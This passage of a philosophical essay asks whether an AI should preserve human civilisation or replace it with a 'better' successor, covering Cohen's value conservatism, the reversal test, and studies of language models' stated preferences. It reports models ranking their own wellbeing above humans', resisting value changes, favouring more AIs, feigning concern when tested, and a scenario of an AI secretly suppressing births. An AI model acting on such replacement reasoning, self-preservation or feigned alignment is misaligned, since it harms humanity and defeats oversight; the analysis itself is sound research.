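| Compensation | Impossible | Possible for some people | Few people have lost anything they had a claim to |
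| Person-affecting view | Worse for everyone alive, unless Epicurus was right | Worse for many people alive | Not clearly worse for anyone who would exist either way |

A fall in births is therefore the hardest case to object to on behalf of individuals. Someone who longs for grandchildren may be disappointed, but has no right to make a daughter have children. On an equivalence view, there is nothing to regret if people choose freely and nobody suffers. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He saw nothing wrong with one person remaining celibate, but thought that everyone refusing to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable.

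If the AI designed the companions to reduce births and kept this secret, people didn't know what they were choosing, and their consent counts for much less. One test is whether they would make the same choices if the AI told them its purpose and its forecast. The test is harder to apply if the AI merely gave people what they asked for and foresaw the result. Even full disclosure might not help much, since no couple could reverse the decline by having another child.

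### Whether protecting every person protects a civilisation

A rule that protected every person could still allow a civilisation to end, because it wouldn't ensure that there was a next generation. No one has a duty to have children, so everyone could stop without violating anyone's rights. A civilisation could also lose its self-government without anyone dying. If each generation handed a little more authority to the AI, people born in 2200 might live under a ruler they hadn't chosen and lacked the skills to replace. They couldn't complain of being worse off, because without the AI they would never have existed. They could still claim a right to govern themselves, if they wanted to use it.

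Protecting people still does a lot to preserve a civilisation in the short run. An AI that could not kill, sterilise or deceive anyone would have no quick way to replace humanity, and people would have generations to notice what was happening and change course. Living people might also have a claim to help in continuing humanity. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, from cancer research to writing music, depends on their expecting others to come after them. If he is right, living people have an interest in humanity's continuation that an AI ought to take into account, for example by making it easier to raise children and by leaving important work for people to do.

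That interest lasts only as long as people have it. Suppose that, after several centuries of comfort, the last few million people know they are the last and don't mind. Nobody has forced or misled them, and nobody will be worse off when they are gone. Rights, consent and compensation then give no reason to regret the end of human civilisation. Anyone who still thinks it would be a loss has to believe that a civilisation can be worth keeping for its own sake.

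## The value of existing societies compared with better ones

The best-known argument for keeping valuable things for their own sake comes from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen. Shortly before his death in 2009, he defended conservatism about value, the view that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. If he was right, an AI that found a better civilisation would still have a reason to keep ours, even if the last people in ours didn't mind it ending.

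### Cohen's argument

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes the conservative attitude as a bias in favour of retaining what is of value. He gives the example of his own college, All Souls. If its fellows could make it better at promoting research, but only by changing it so drastically that it was no longer the same institution, Cohen thinks they should refuse. He argues against theories such as the total view, which treat people and institutions only as containers of value that should be replaced whenever others would hold more.

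Cohen thinks a thing can matter as the particular valuable thing it is (particular value), and also because of its relation to someone (personal value). Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. They imagine that Michelangelo carved it from a unique material, and could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve by destroying *David* and reusing the material. Someone who let him do so would value beauty but not the beautiful thing in front of them. A wedding dress has personal value for the woman who wore it, and a finer dress could not replace it.

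Cohen applies both ideas to humanity. He thinks human beings are valuable creatures, and that we have a further reason to preserve them because they are us. He would not want to remove all our faults, and would hesitate to let geneticists eliminate envy, because our bad traits are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. His argument does not require humans to be the best possible beings. If evolution had given us a different nature, that nature would have been the one worth keeping, so an AI can't refute Cohen by finding a better species.

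It is less clear that existence by itself makes the difference in Cohen's examples. Pugh and colleagues change the story so that Michelangelo carves Eve without harming *David*, then immediately thinks of a better statue and wants to break up Eve to make it. This seems much less objectionable, and they think the reason is that Eve has no history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who want the best outcome can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as another source of value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, though it describes another case that does, for people who already share his attitude. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to psychology, since people become attached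 to things that are part of their lives and find it painful to break an attachment.

The choice between these explanations would affect how an AI should treat us. If existence itself counts, there is a reason to preserve any valuable civilisation from the day it begins. If history counts, ours has several thousand years more of it than any civilisation an AI could start now, although a new one that lasted a million years would eventually have a longer history than ours has today. If only the pain of lost attachments counts, this reason would not apply to an AI that killed everyone painlessly, because nobody would be left to feel the loss.

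Cohen's argument also requires that civilisation exist as a thing in its own right. Pugh and colleagues object that particular people exist, rather than "humanity" in the abstract, and that future people don't exist yet. But an institution can outlast its members, as All Souls has since its founding in 1438. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) explicitly includes cultures, institutions and practices among the things worth preserving. Human civilisation could qualify too, as could each of its thousands of languages. A consistent conservative would regret the loss of the many languages and cultures that humans have already displaced, as well as the prospect of an AI displacing the rest.

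### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen did not make the bias absolute. He thought people might rightly replace a valuable thing with something sufficiently better, but should still regret the loss. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes a passage in which Cohen declines to say how much weight the bias should have when it conflicts with other truths.

In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Bader reviews the book of that name, which contains Cohen's essay, and puts the condition into a formula. Let x be the value an existing thing has in itself, y the value its replacement would have, and Δ(x) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. Replacement is justified only if

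y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose our civilisation is worth 100 in itself and gets an extra 20 for already existing. An AI should then reject a replacement worth 115 and accept one worth 130. This protects people against an AI that would replace their society for a small improvement. But in Shulman and Bostrom's example, digital minds get 120 times as much life from the same energy. If this made their civilisation worth 12,000, the AI would keep ours only if the extra weight exceeded 11,900, or 119 times our civilisation's value in itself. Few people who find Cohen's examples persuasive would set the extra weight that high.

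An AI could avoid most of this conflict by building the new civilisation somewhere else. Replacing ours would then add only the value that digital minds could create with our planet. If a civilisation spread over many galaxies gains very little from one more planet, an extra weight of 20 on existing societies might be more than enough to favour keeping ours. But if value adds up without limit, as on the total view, the last planet is worth as much as the first, and the bias towards existing societies is too weak to prevent replacement.

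The answer may also depend on whether the AI counts a society as one civilisation or as several cultures. Bader asks what kind of function Δ, the extra value given to something that already exists, is. Suppose something worth x gets an extra x² ÷ 100. One civilisation worth 100 then gets an extra 100, but ten cultures worth 10 each get an extra 1 apiece, or 10 in all. An AI that counted the same people as one civilisation rather than ten cultures would therefore give ten times as much extra value to preserving them.

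Bader's most serious objection is that the replacement will also exist once the AI has built it. Suppose it would be worth 115. Beforehand, the AI should reject it because our civilisation counts for 120. Afterwards, the replacement has its own extra 20, so the AI compares a loss of 120 with a gain of 135 and concludes that it did well. The AI would also have a reason to protect the civilisation it should never have built. A civilisation worth 130 would have been good enough to replace ours, but it would be only 15 better than the new one, which is too little to justify a second replacement.

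An AI could avoid congratulating itself in this way if it treated destroying a valuable thing as a failure of respect, instead of adding points to the thing's value. Bader thinks this approach is more promising. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours what he calls object-affecting conservatism. By reasoning similar to the person-affecting view, destroying a civilisation affects something that exists, whereas never building another one does not. A large enough improvement would then no longer automatically outweigh the protection of an existing civilisation, although people would still have to decide whether anything could override it.

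### What humanity's future means to the living

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler uses two thought experiments to argue that people's present projects depend on others coming after them. In the first, readers imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. In the second, everyone becomes infertile, so the people already alive are the last generation. He expects that many people would lose heart in both cases, although their own lives would be no shorter.

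Scheffler's argument is partly a psychological prediction, and it could be wrong. People already know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, yet they go on writing music. They may need only a long future, not an endless one, or they might find comfort in looking after one another. Even if Scheffler is right, people might be content with successors who were not human. A digital audience could listen to human music, and Danaher hopes that artificial offspring could continue human-like lives. The argument is strongest for projects that non-human successors could not continue, such as raising a family or keeping up a religious tradition meant for human worshippers.

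Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake. He bases this on human capacities such as complex language, moral thought, art and science. Valuing humanity this way doesn't require wanting as many humans as possible, just as wanting tigers to survive doesn't require wanting a world full of them. Frick can therefore regret the peaceful end of humanity without accepting the total view, under which an AI should keep adding happy beings.

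Final value alone, though, may not give an AI enough reason to keep our civilisation. A few thousand captives could keep the species going, and digital minds could also have language, morality and art. If only those capacities matter, humanity's successors could carry on what was valuable about it. An AI would prefer us to a new species with more of those capacities only if it also accepted Cohen's view that the beings who already have them are worth keeping as the particular beings they are.

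### Loyalty and the charge of speciesism

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003, Bernard Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know human history well and conclude that their part of the universe would be better without us. If the moral question is what an impartial observer would prefer, humans should help them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is which side we are on. In his view, people who joined the aliens would be betraying humanity, and he suspects that the wish to justify ourselves to some higher authority is close to self-hatred.

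*Should The Future Be Human?* describes a similar case in which people detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. According to the essay, if people could stop the fleet with a computer virus, even Larry Page would probably want them to use it.

In 2025, one critic of successionism wrote that she preferred her own family to other people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for kinder, smarter and happier replacements. She felt the same about humanity and saw no need for a theory that would make her preference objectively correct. Another critic argued the same year that people can have goals, and defend their own part of the universe, without first proving that nothing else could use it better.

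One objection is that racists also prefer their own kind, and most people now think that skin colour gives nobody a stronger claim to life. If species is equally arbitrary, favouring humans over equally conscious machines would be speciesism, the prejudice Page accused Musk of. An evolutionary origin would not justify the preference, because evolution may also have given us a wish to hurt our rivals, which people try to overcome.

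Resisting one's own destruction isn't a form of prejudice. *Should The Future Be Human?* asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out her people would have been racist. Calling her racist would be a very strange use of the word. The essay appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, and adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. This argument applies to a successor that uses force, but a family that prefers human grandchildren to digital ones needs a different defence, because nobody is attacking it.

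Williams argues that favouring humans differs from racism. Racists have rarely said that being white was a sufficient reason to favour someone. They have usually claimed, falsely, that other races were less intelligent or less honest. By contrast, people openly treat someone's being human as a reason to help them. Williams doesn't think this implies that humans matter more to the universe, because he doesn't think anything matters to the universe. In his view, people act from a human point of view because they have no other. A critic could reply that a prejudice is still a prejudice when people admit to it, and that an honest racist would be no better than a dishonest one.

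A more useful distinction is between favouring some people and harming others. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's food to do it. Racism is wrong largely because it harms people who exist. If humanity declines to create digital minds that would replace it, nobody loses anything, because those minds never exist. Once digital minds do exist, it would be wrong on the same grounds for humans to enslave or kill them. Favouring humans can therefore justify keeping a human civilisation without justifying human supremacy.

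Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between existing societies and better ones. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they say that they care about minds of every kind and would like humans to share the universe with strange new civilisations one day. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect it to kill everyone and then produce nothing of value to anybody. Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, with no conscious audience. A person can oppose that outcome without favouring humans, but this objection depends on a prediction about the successors we would probably get. If an AI could create a flourishing civilisation, Yudkowsky and Soares would still call killing people to make way for it a grotesque tragedy, but their objection would then rest on the harm to the people killed.

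### Running the reversal test

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. People who defend their civilisation might likewise prefer it only because it is the one they have.

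Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they reject that too, they should explain why the present amount is better than both. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, but it can also be run on a whole civilisation:

1. Choose a quality that comes in degrees, such as how readily people cooperate with strangers.
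2. Ask whether an AI should replace our civilisation with a more cooperative one. A defender of humanity says no.
3. Ask whether it should replace ours with a less cooperative one. The defender says no again.
4. Ask why the present level is better than both. Few points on a long scale are better than the points on either side, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if history had brought us to one of them.
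5. If the defender has no good explanation, suspect a bias towards the status quo.

One possible explanation is that human nature and human institutions have survived a long process of selection. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness, and that people no longer live in the conditions they evolved for. Societies may likewise have lasted because they were good at conquering their neighbours. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, is more sympathetic to the bias and suggests that such inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. That may be true of everyday choices, but our ancestors never had to choose between civilisations.

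The defender could also point to the risk of unforeseen losses, though Bostrom and Ord reply that there may be unforeseen gains too. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, could not have predicted literature or music when deciding whether to become as intelligent as we are. But the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect more disappointment than pleasant surprise from the world that an AI ranks highest. The tribe's members also would not have benefited from literature or music if they had died to make room for us.

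A better explanation is that steps 2 and 3 each change how cooperative civilisation is and also get rid of everybody in it. The defender can object to getting rid of people in both steps without thinking that the present level of cooperation is ideal. She might welcome more cooperation if nobody had to disappear. Bostrom and Ord would treat getting rid of people as a transition cost, which a permanent improvement can eventually outweigh. The defender needs to say that ending people's lives or their society isn't merely such a cost.

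Bostrom and Ord propose a second test for people who oppose a change because of its transition costs. Suppose a chemical in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people are about to become cleverer than they originally were. Nobody would poison the water again to prevent this. Higher intelligence must therefore be an improvement, and objecting to getting it by other means looks like bias.

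The same test gives a different result for replacement. Suppose a natural virus is slowly ending humanity and leaving happier minds in our place, and a vaccine would stop it. If our preference for humanity were only an attachment to present conditions, using the vaccine should seem as absurd as poisoning the water, but most people would surely use it. Successionists could attribute this choice to the same bias, but they would then need evidence for the bias other than the test.

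Bostrom and Ord note that their first test is less decisive for large changes. If a small change in either direction would make things worse, we must be very close to an optimum. If only huge changes would make things worse, the optimum could be almost anywhere between them, which is much less of a coincidence. This limits what the test can show about replacing a civilisation, which is about as large as a change can be.

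Nebel argues that it can be fully rational to prefer something because it is the status quo, if there is a deeper reason that applies only to what exists. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with new signs and new memories for every driver. The fact that Britain already drives on the left seems to be no reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value of its own. In the Book of Job, by contrast, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job should not think of his new children as making up for the ones he lost, even if they are just as good.

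An AI could use this distinction to decide which parts of a civilisation to leave alone. Electric plugs are like the side of the road people drive on, and the AI could improve them without regret. Languages, friendships and religious traditions are more like Job's children. Conservatism explains why someone might resist changing them in either direction, since either change would destroy something valuable. A consistent conservative would also defend an existing digital civilisation if an AI proposed to replace it with humans. Nebel says conservatism only partly answers the reversal test, because the reason to keep what exists may still be weaker than the reason to improve it.

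### The injustices in what exists

Existing societies also contain slavery, extreme poverty and cruelty to animals, and a bias towards preserving what exists could protect these too. Most reforms have had opponents who appealed to tradition. People held in labour camps may care little about the particular value of the society that imprisons them.

Cohen replies that justice always overrides the conservative bias. Nebel adds that conservatism gives a reason to keep valuable things, and injustice isn't valuable. An AI could therefore abolish slavery without violating Cohen's principle, even if slavery were thousands of years old. It would be much harder to justify abolishing humanity in the name of justice, because justice is owed to people, and killing the victims of an injustice does not give them what they are owed.

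But if justice always takes priority over preserving what exists, an AI might have a reason to change people drastically. Cohen thought justice should remove the effects of brute luck on how people fare, and Pugh and colleagues point out that natural talent is a matter of luck. His view could therefore support altering everyone's genes to make talents more equal, although he wanted to keep some of our faults as part of what we are. He does not explain how to tell those faults from the injustices that should be removed. An AI that misjudged the difference could destroy most of human civilisation while making people's lives perfectly fair.

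Bader raises the related problem that if good things deserve extra weight because they exist, bad things may deserve extra weight against them. Suppose an unjust regime has a value of −10, but counts as −13 because it exists. A new regime worth −12 would then look like an improvement. Once it existed, it would count as −15, so an AI with this bias would prefer another new one worth −14. After ten such replacements, the regime would be worth −30. A conservative can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but Bader would ask why existence should matter for them alone. The conservative has an answer if destroying something is wrong because it fails to respect the thing's value, since a thing with no value gives us nothing to respect.

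### Chosen change and imposed change

Conservatism allows some change. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity and moved from quills to computers without losing its identity. A glass tower in the main quad or a gym in the chapel would not fit that identity. They call a change "organic" if it preserves people's sense of a shared history. Speed isn't decisive, because workers could install electricity in a week without harm, while a glass tower would be out of place even if it took a century to build.

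Human civilisation has always changed, and freezing it could destroy something valuable about it. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a future locked into the values of the twenty-first century dystopian, and ask readers to imagine if people had locked in their values thousands of years ago. An AI that took conservatism seriously would therefore have to preserve people's ability to change their society, and protecting Earth under close supervision might not preserve it.

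Who decides also matters. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man called Charles, whose pathological envy is damaging his marriage. He chooses to take a drug that reduces his envy because he values the marriage more. A government that forced the drug on him would be ignoring whatever value he placed on his own nature, even if the result were the same. His wife can love him while sharing his hope that he will change, but if she exchanged him for a less envious husband, she would be treating him as replaceable. An AI could similarly help people overcome their faults without looking for a better species.

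The 2025 critic who compared humanity with her family would accept very large changes if each generation endorsed them and descended from the one before. She contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with an imagined case in which chimpanzees farm llamas. The llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. They might be better than the chimpanzees' own descendants would have been, but they would still have been imposed from outside.

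A change may be bad even if people choose it. Cohen imagines a man who gradually replaces his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "a ghastly scenario" even though nobody is forcing him. A civilisation could likewise make one sensible upgrade after another until nothing remained that its founders would have recognised. People's choices can also be unreliable when their adviser is a superintelligence that could persuade them of almost anything. But people who change themselves can stop halfway and argue about what to keep, while an outside judge that has already decided what the best civilisation is has no need to let them.

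According to Pugh and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Adams thinks that people can reasonably choose a free society without claiming that it is better than every alternative. It is enough, in his words, that the society "is good, and worth loving". Even if an AI correctly judged that another civilisation would be happier, imposing that civilisation could still be wrong.

### Whether these reasons would apply to an AI

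Many of these arguments give humans reasons that an AI might not share. A woman has a reason to keep her own wedding dress that a stranger doesn't have, and "they are us" would not be true if an AI said it. Williams's appeal to loyalty gives humans a reason to resist his aliens, but gives the aliens no reason to change their minds. The claim that anyone may defend their own goals without justifying them could even support an AI that wanted to replace us.

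A stranger has a reason not to burn a dress that matters to someone else. An AI that cared about people could likewise respect their attachment to humanity without sharing it.

| Reason to keep human civilisation | Whether it would apply to an AI that is not human |
|---|---|
| Particular value (Cohen) | Yes, if Cohen is right, because anyone can recognise a valuable thing |
| Humanity's final value (Frick) | Yes, but the AI might find the same capacities in digital minds |
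| Personal value (Cohen) and the pain of lost attachments (Quigley) | Only through concern for the people who are attached |
| Present projects that need a future (Scheffler) | Only through concern for living people, and only while they have such projects |
| Loyalty to one's own kind (Williams) | No, unless the AI counts itself as one of us |

Particular value gives an AI the most direct reason to preserve an existing society, since it does not depend on the AI's being human or on anyone's feelings. Philosophers also dispute this reason most, because history and attachment can explain many of Cohen's examples without it. Reasons based on concern for people are less controversial, but they rely on facts that an AI could change. If it gradually persuaded everyone to love their digital successors and lose interest in human descendants, people would no longer have an attachment to humanity's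 future for it to respect. An AI that took people's present attachments seriously would therefore have to avoid creating new ones just to make replacement easier.

It is less clear whether an AI could count itself as one of us. Cohen's idea of personal value seems to depend on a shared history, and an AI that learned from human writing and worked among people for centuries might share ours. It could then regard human civilisation as its own, much as a fellow who arrives at All Souls from abroad can come to care about the college. But the AI might share that history without caring about it.

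## What current AI models prefer when asked

Language models learn from human writing, so their stated preferences offer an early look at whether an AI trained on human culture would come to value humanity. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcomes they preferred. *Utility Engineering*, the resulting paper, reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued some people's lives far above others and ranked its own wellbeing above that of many humans. Critics soon found that the size of these preferences depends heavily on how the question is worded.

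### Turning choices into numbers

Each question describes two outcomes and asks the model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. One pair is saving a child from a terminal illness or saving OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from permanent deletion. The main list had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so the team asked about roughly 9,000 of them. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* reports asking each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

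The team then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. A utility here is a number showing how highly a model ranks an outcome, and using one doesn't make the model a utilitarian. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1.0, y averages 0.4 and both variances are 0.25, then z is 0.85 and the model should choose x about 80% of the time.

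This method would fail if a model had no stable ranking of outcomes. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted the preferred option in new pairs 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers, so GPT-4o's answers are much more consistent than random ones. But a fitted utility reflects how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which may not match how strongly the model prefers it.

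### Exchange rates between lives

To compare the lives of different groups, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another. Suppose N American lives have a utility of ln(N), and N Japanese lives have a utility of ln(N) + 2.3. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this rate. They also implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives.

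Another experiment compared extra years of healthy life for particular people and AIs. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of certain people. When asked directly, it may deny preferring people from one country to those from another.

On the logarithmic curve, every doubling of the number of people saved adds the same utility, so saving two people instead of one counts for as much as saving eight billion instead of four billion. On the total view, the second gain is four billion times as large if the lives are equally good.

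Suppose an AI with curves like these had to choose between eight billion humans and the 960 billion digital minds that could run on the same energy. If both curves had the same slope, it would choose the humans only if one human life were worth more than 120 digital lives. If the curve for digital minds were 10% steeper, that threshold would rise to about 950. A small error in a curve fitted to small groups could therefore reverse the predicted choice between civilisations.

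### What happens when the wording changes

In the original questions, a model is asked, for example, whether it would prefer 600 Christians or 500 Muslims to be saved from a terminal illness, without being told what happens to the other group. One critic reran the published code with options that also specified who would die.

| What GPT-4o treated as equal | Original wording | Wording that says who dies |
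|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them became much smaller. The critic thinks models often treat the two options as news. For example, someone might be more pleased to hear that they are getting $30 than that a stranger has recovered from an illness, but still be unwilling to let the stranger die for $30.

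In the critic's tests, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, chose $30 over saving a life 68% of the time when the life was option A, but almost never when the $30 was option A. When the wording made clear that the person would otherwise die, it chose to save the life in both orders. The study's lead author replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the life when he tried the original question, and that the team had meant to compare the states of the world each option would suggest if read as news. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the resulting exchange rates do not show what a model would trade a life for.

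Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes mattered. They translated the questions, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities before and after each change were strongly correlated. But the correlation can be strong even when an exchange rate changes a lot. Suppose a model scores saving 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people from each of two groups, and each score is the natural logarithm of the number saved plus a constant for the group. If new wording cut the exchange rate between the groups from 6.2 to 1.7, the old and new utilities would still have a correlation of about 0.97, because the number of people saved accounts for most of the variation.

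*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in political questionnaires. Average answers to 62 matched questions correlated at 0.92 or higher between the official and paraphrased versions. Yet paraphrasing the English questionnaire moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

### Indifference, refusal and the meaning of "you"

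When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was labelled "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. When researchers present the outcomes in both orders and average the results, a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time. Averaging also made the utilities better at predicting new answers, which supports this interpretation.

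A forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a refusal to compare. A model might always answer "A" because it values two groups equally or because it thinks nobody should rank them. If the options were humanity and a successor, a model with the first view might accept a coin toss, while one with the second would object to anyone making the choice.

Another problem with the finding that GPT-4o is selfish is that the model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI. The critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years for "you" much more than for "you" described as an AI assistant, and least for an AI assistant that wasn't "you". GPT-4o's apparent selfishness could partly be the ordinary self-interest of the people whose writing it learned from.

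Snap answers may also differ from considered ones. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a discussion of the results and of a later rerun on newer models, quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates come much closer to one when models reason before answering. A commenter there goes further than Mazeika, concluding that the effect disappears in reasoning models. A superintelligence would presumably think before deciding humanity's fate, so its considered preferences would matter more. But more thought would not necessarily favour us, since careful reasoning also produced the case for replacing humanity.

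### Preferences about AIs and humanity

The published examples of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include AIs gaining citizenship in Japan and the legal right to own property, but not a choice between human civilisation and a digital successor. In the most closely related results, more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power through force. Models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied, and larger models were less willing to have their values changed.

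The first result is reassuring, but the other two would be worrying in a system that could act on its preferences. An AI could avoid violence and still want its own kind to inherit the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the answers do not show models actively resisting changes to their values. The models they list date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind those of late 2026.

Further training can quickly change what a model says about humanity. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples didn't mention humanity's future, but on a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. A model's friendly answers before further training are therefore weak evidence of how it will answer afterwards.

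### Replacing a model's preferences with an assembly's

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Citizens' assemblies are groups of people chosen by lot to represent the public. For each question, a large Llama model, made by Meta, played six American citizens with ages, jobs and incomes from census data. If four of the six preferred one outcome, the team trained a smaller Llama model to choose it about 67% of the time.

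The smaller model's answers matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. The test was easier than it sounds because the 12,746 questions covered only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, so both outcomes in a test question had usually appeared in training. Training also reduced the model's political bias, which is some evidence of a broader effect.

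The experiment shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences fairly easily. It doesn't show what real citizens would want, and the team calls it a proof of concept. Even a real American assembly would represent only about 4% of humanity.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its model to have. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. This would rule out sudden extermination, and "disempower" also covers some futures in which everyone survives, such as those where people are held captive or live on a protected Earth but no longer make their own decisions. It is less clear whether the rule would prevent a gradual extinction in which people freely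 chose to have fewer children.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) forbids Claude to help destroy humanity. This rule is one of several absolute limits on Claude's own actions, not a goal to promote at any cost, so it doesn't require Claude to do everything possible to stop others from destroying humanity. Nor can Claude use the rule to justify seizing power to keep people safe.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that a wide range of people could accept and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also asks Claude to respect what Claude inherits and can't replace, which is close to Cohen's conservatism about value. Anthropic urges extreme caution about giving AIs power that people could not take back. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

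OpenAI relies more on limiting how people may use its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission and rules out using its models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity. It also holds that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. Models should not pursue self-preservation or accumulate resources as ends in themselves, and those acting on a user's behalf should limit side effects and pause for feedback when needed. These rules would not allow an AI to judge which civilisation is better and act on that judgement.

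OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". The main changes in the August 2026 update to the Model Spec, as listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, rather than humanity's survival.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
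| Human survival | Claude must not kill or disempower humanity | Nobody may use its models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity |
| Pluralism | Claude should act in ways many different people could accept | A few people should not control AI |
| Irreversible acts | People should be very cautious about giving AIs power they can't take back | Models should limit side effects and pause for feedback |

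Both companies would reject an AI that replaced humanity with something it considered better. But these documents describe the companies' aims, and a model could recite every rule in them and still have a different objective. Similarly, GPT-4o can deny valuing one nationality above another while its choices suggest otherwise.

### Why a stated preference is weak evidence

When asked for their preferences, current models choose between two outcomes that someone else has described. A superintelligence could search through futures that no researcher had thought to describe, where small errors in its ranking would matter far more. Even among familiar outcomes, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices wrongly predict its choice in 8% of new pairs.

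A ranking of outcomes also doesn't show what an AI would be willing to do to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are an awkward way to represent absolute moral rules. For example, a model might rank human civilisation first but harm people while trying to protect it. Asking which world is better wouldn't distinguish that model from a safer one that gives the same answers.

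Models also do not always follow their own rankings. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. Even these answers were only statements about hypothetical choices. A more capable AI might also realise that researchers were testing it, which would give it a reason to express concern for humanity whether or not it had any. The AI in Turchin's argument similarly behaves well in case it is in a simulation.

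### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could ask models directly about replacement and make clear what happens to existing people under each option. They could give models time to reason, let them decline to choose, and report how much the answers change with the wording. They could also ask, as separate questions, which world is better and whether an AI may use force to bring it about. A model that preferred a digital civilisation but rejected force would be much less dangerous than one that also accepted force.

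A model's stated preference is more convincing if it affects what the model does. *Do LLMs have desires* describes an experiment that uses paired choices to find out what recent models prefer, then tests whether they try harder when offered those outcomes as incentives. Standard science, mathematics and programming tests were unsuitable because telling models to try their hardest did not improve their scores. The experiment instead used tasks such as persuasive essays and translations, where the same instruction did improve the results. If a model worked no harder for an outcome it claimed to prefer, that would be a reason to doubt that the preference guided its behaviour. Greater effort would be better evidence than a choice between two options, though the model might be imitating a motivated person.

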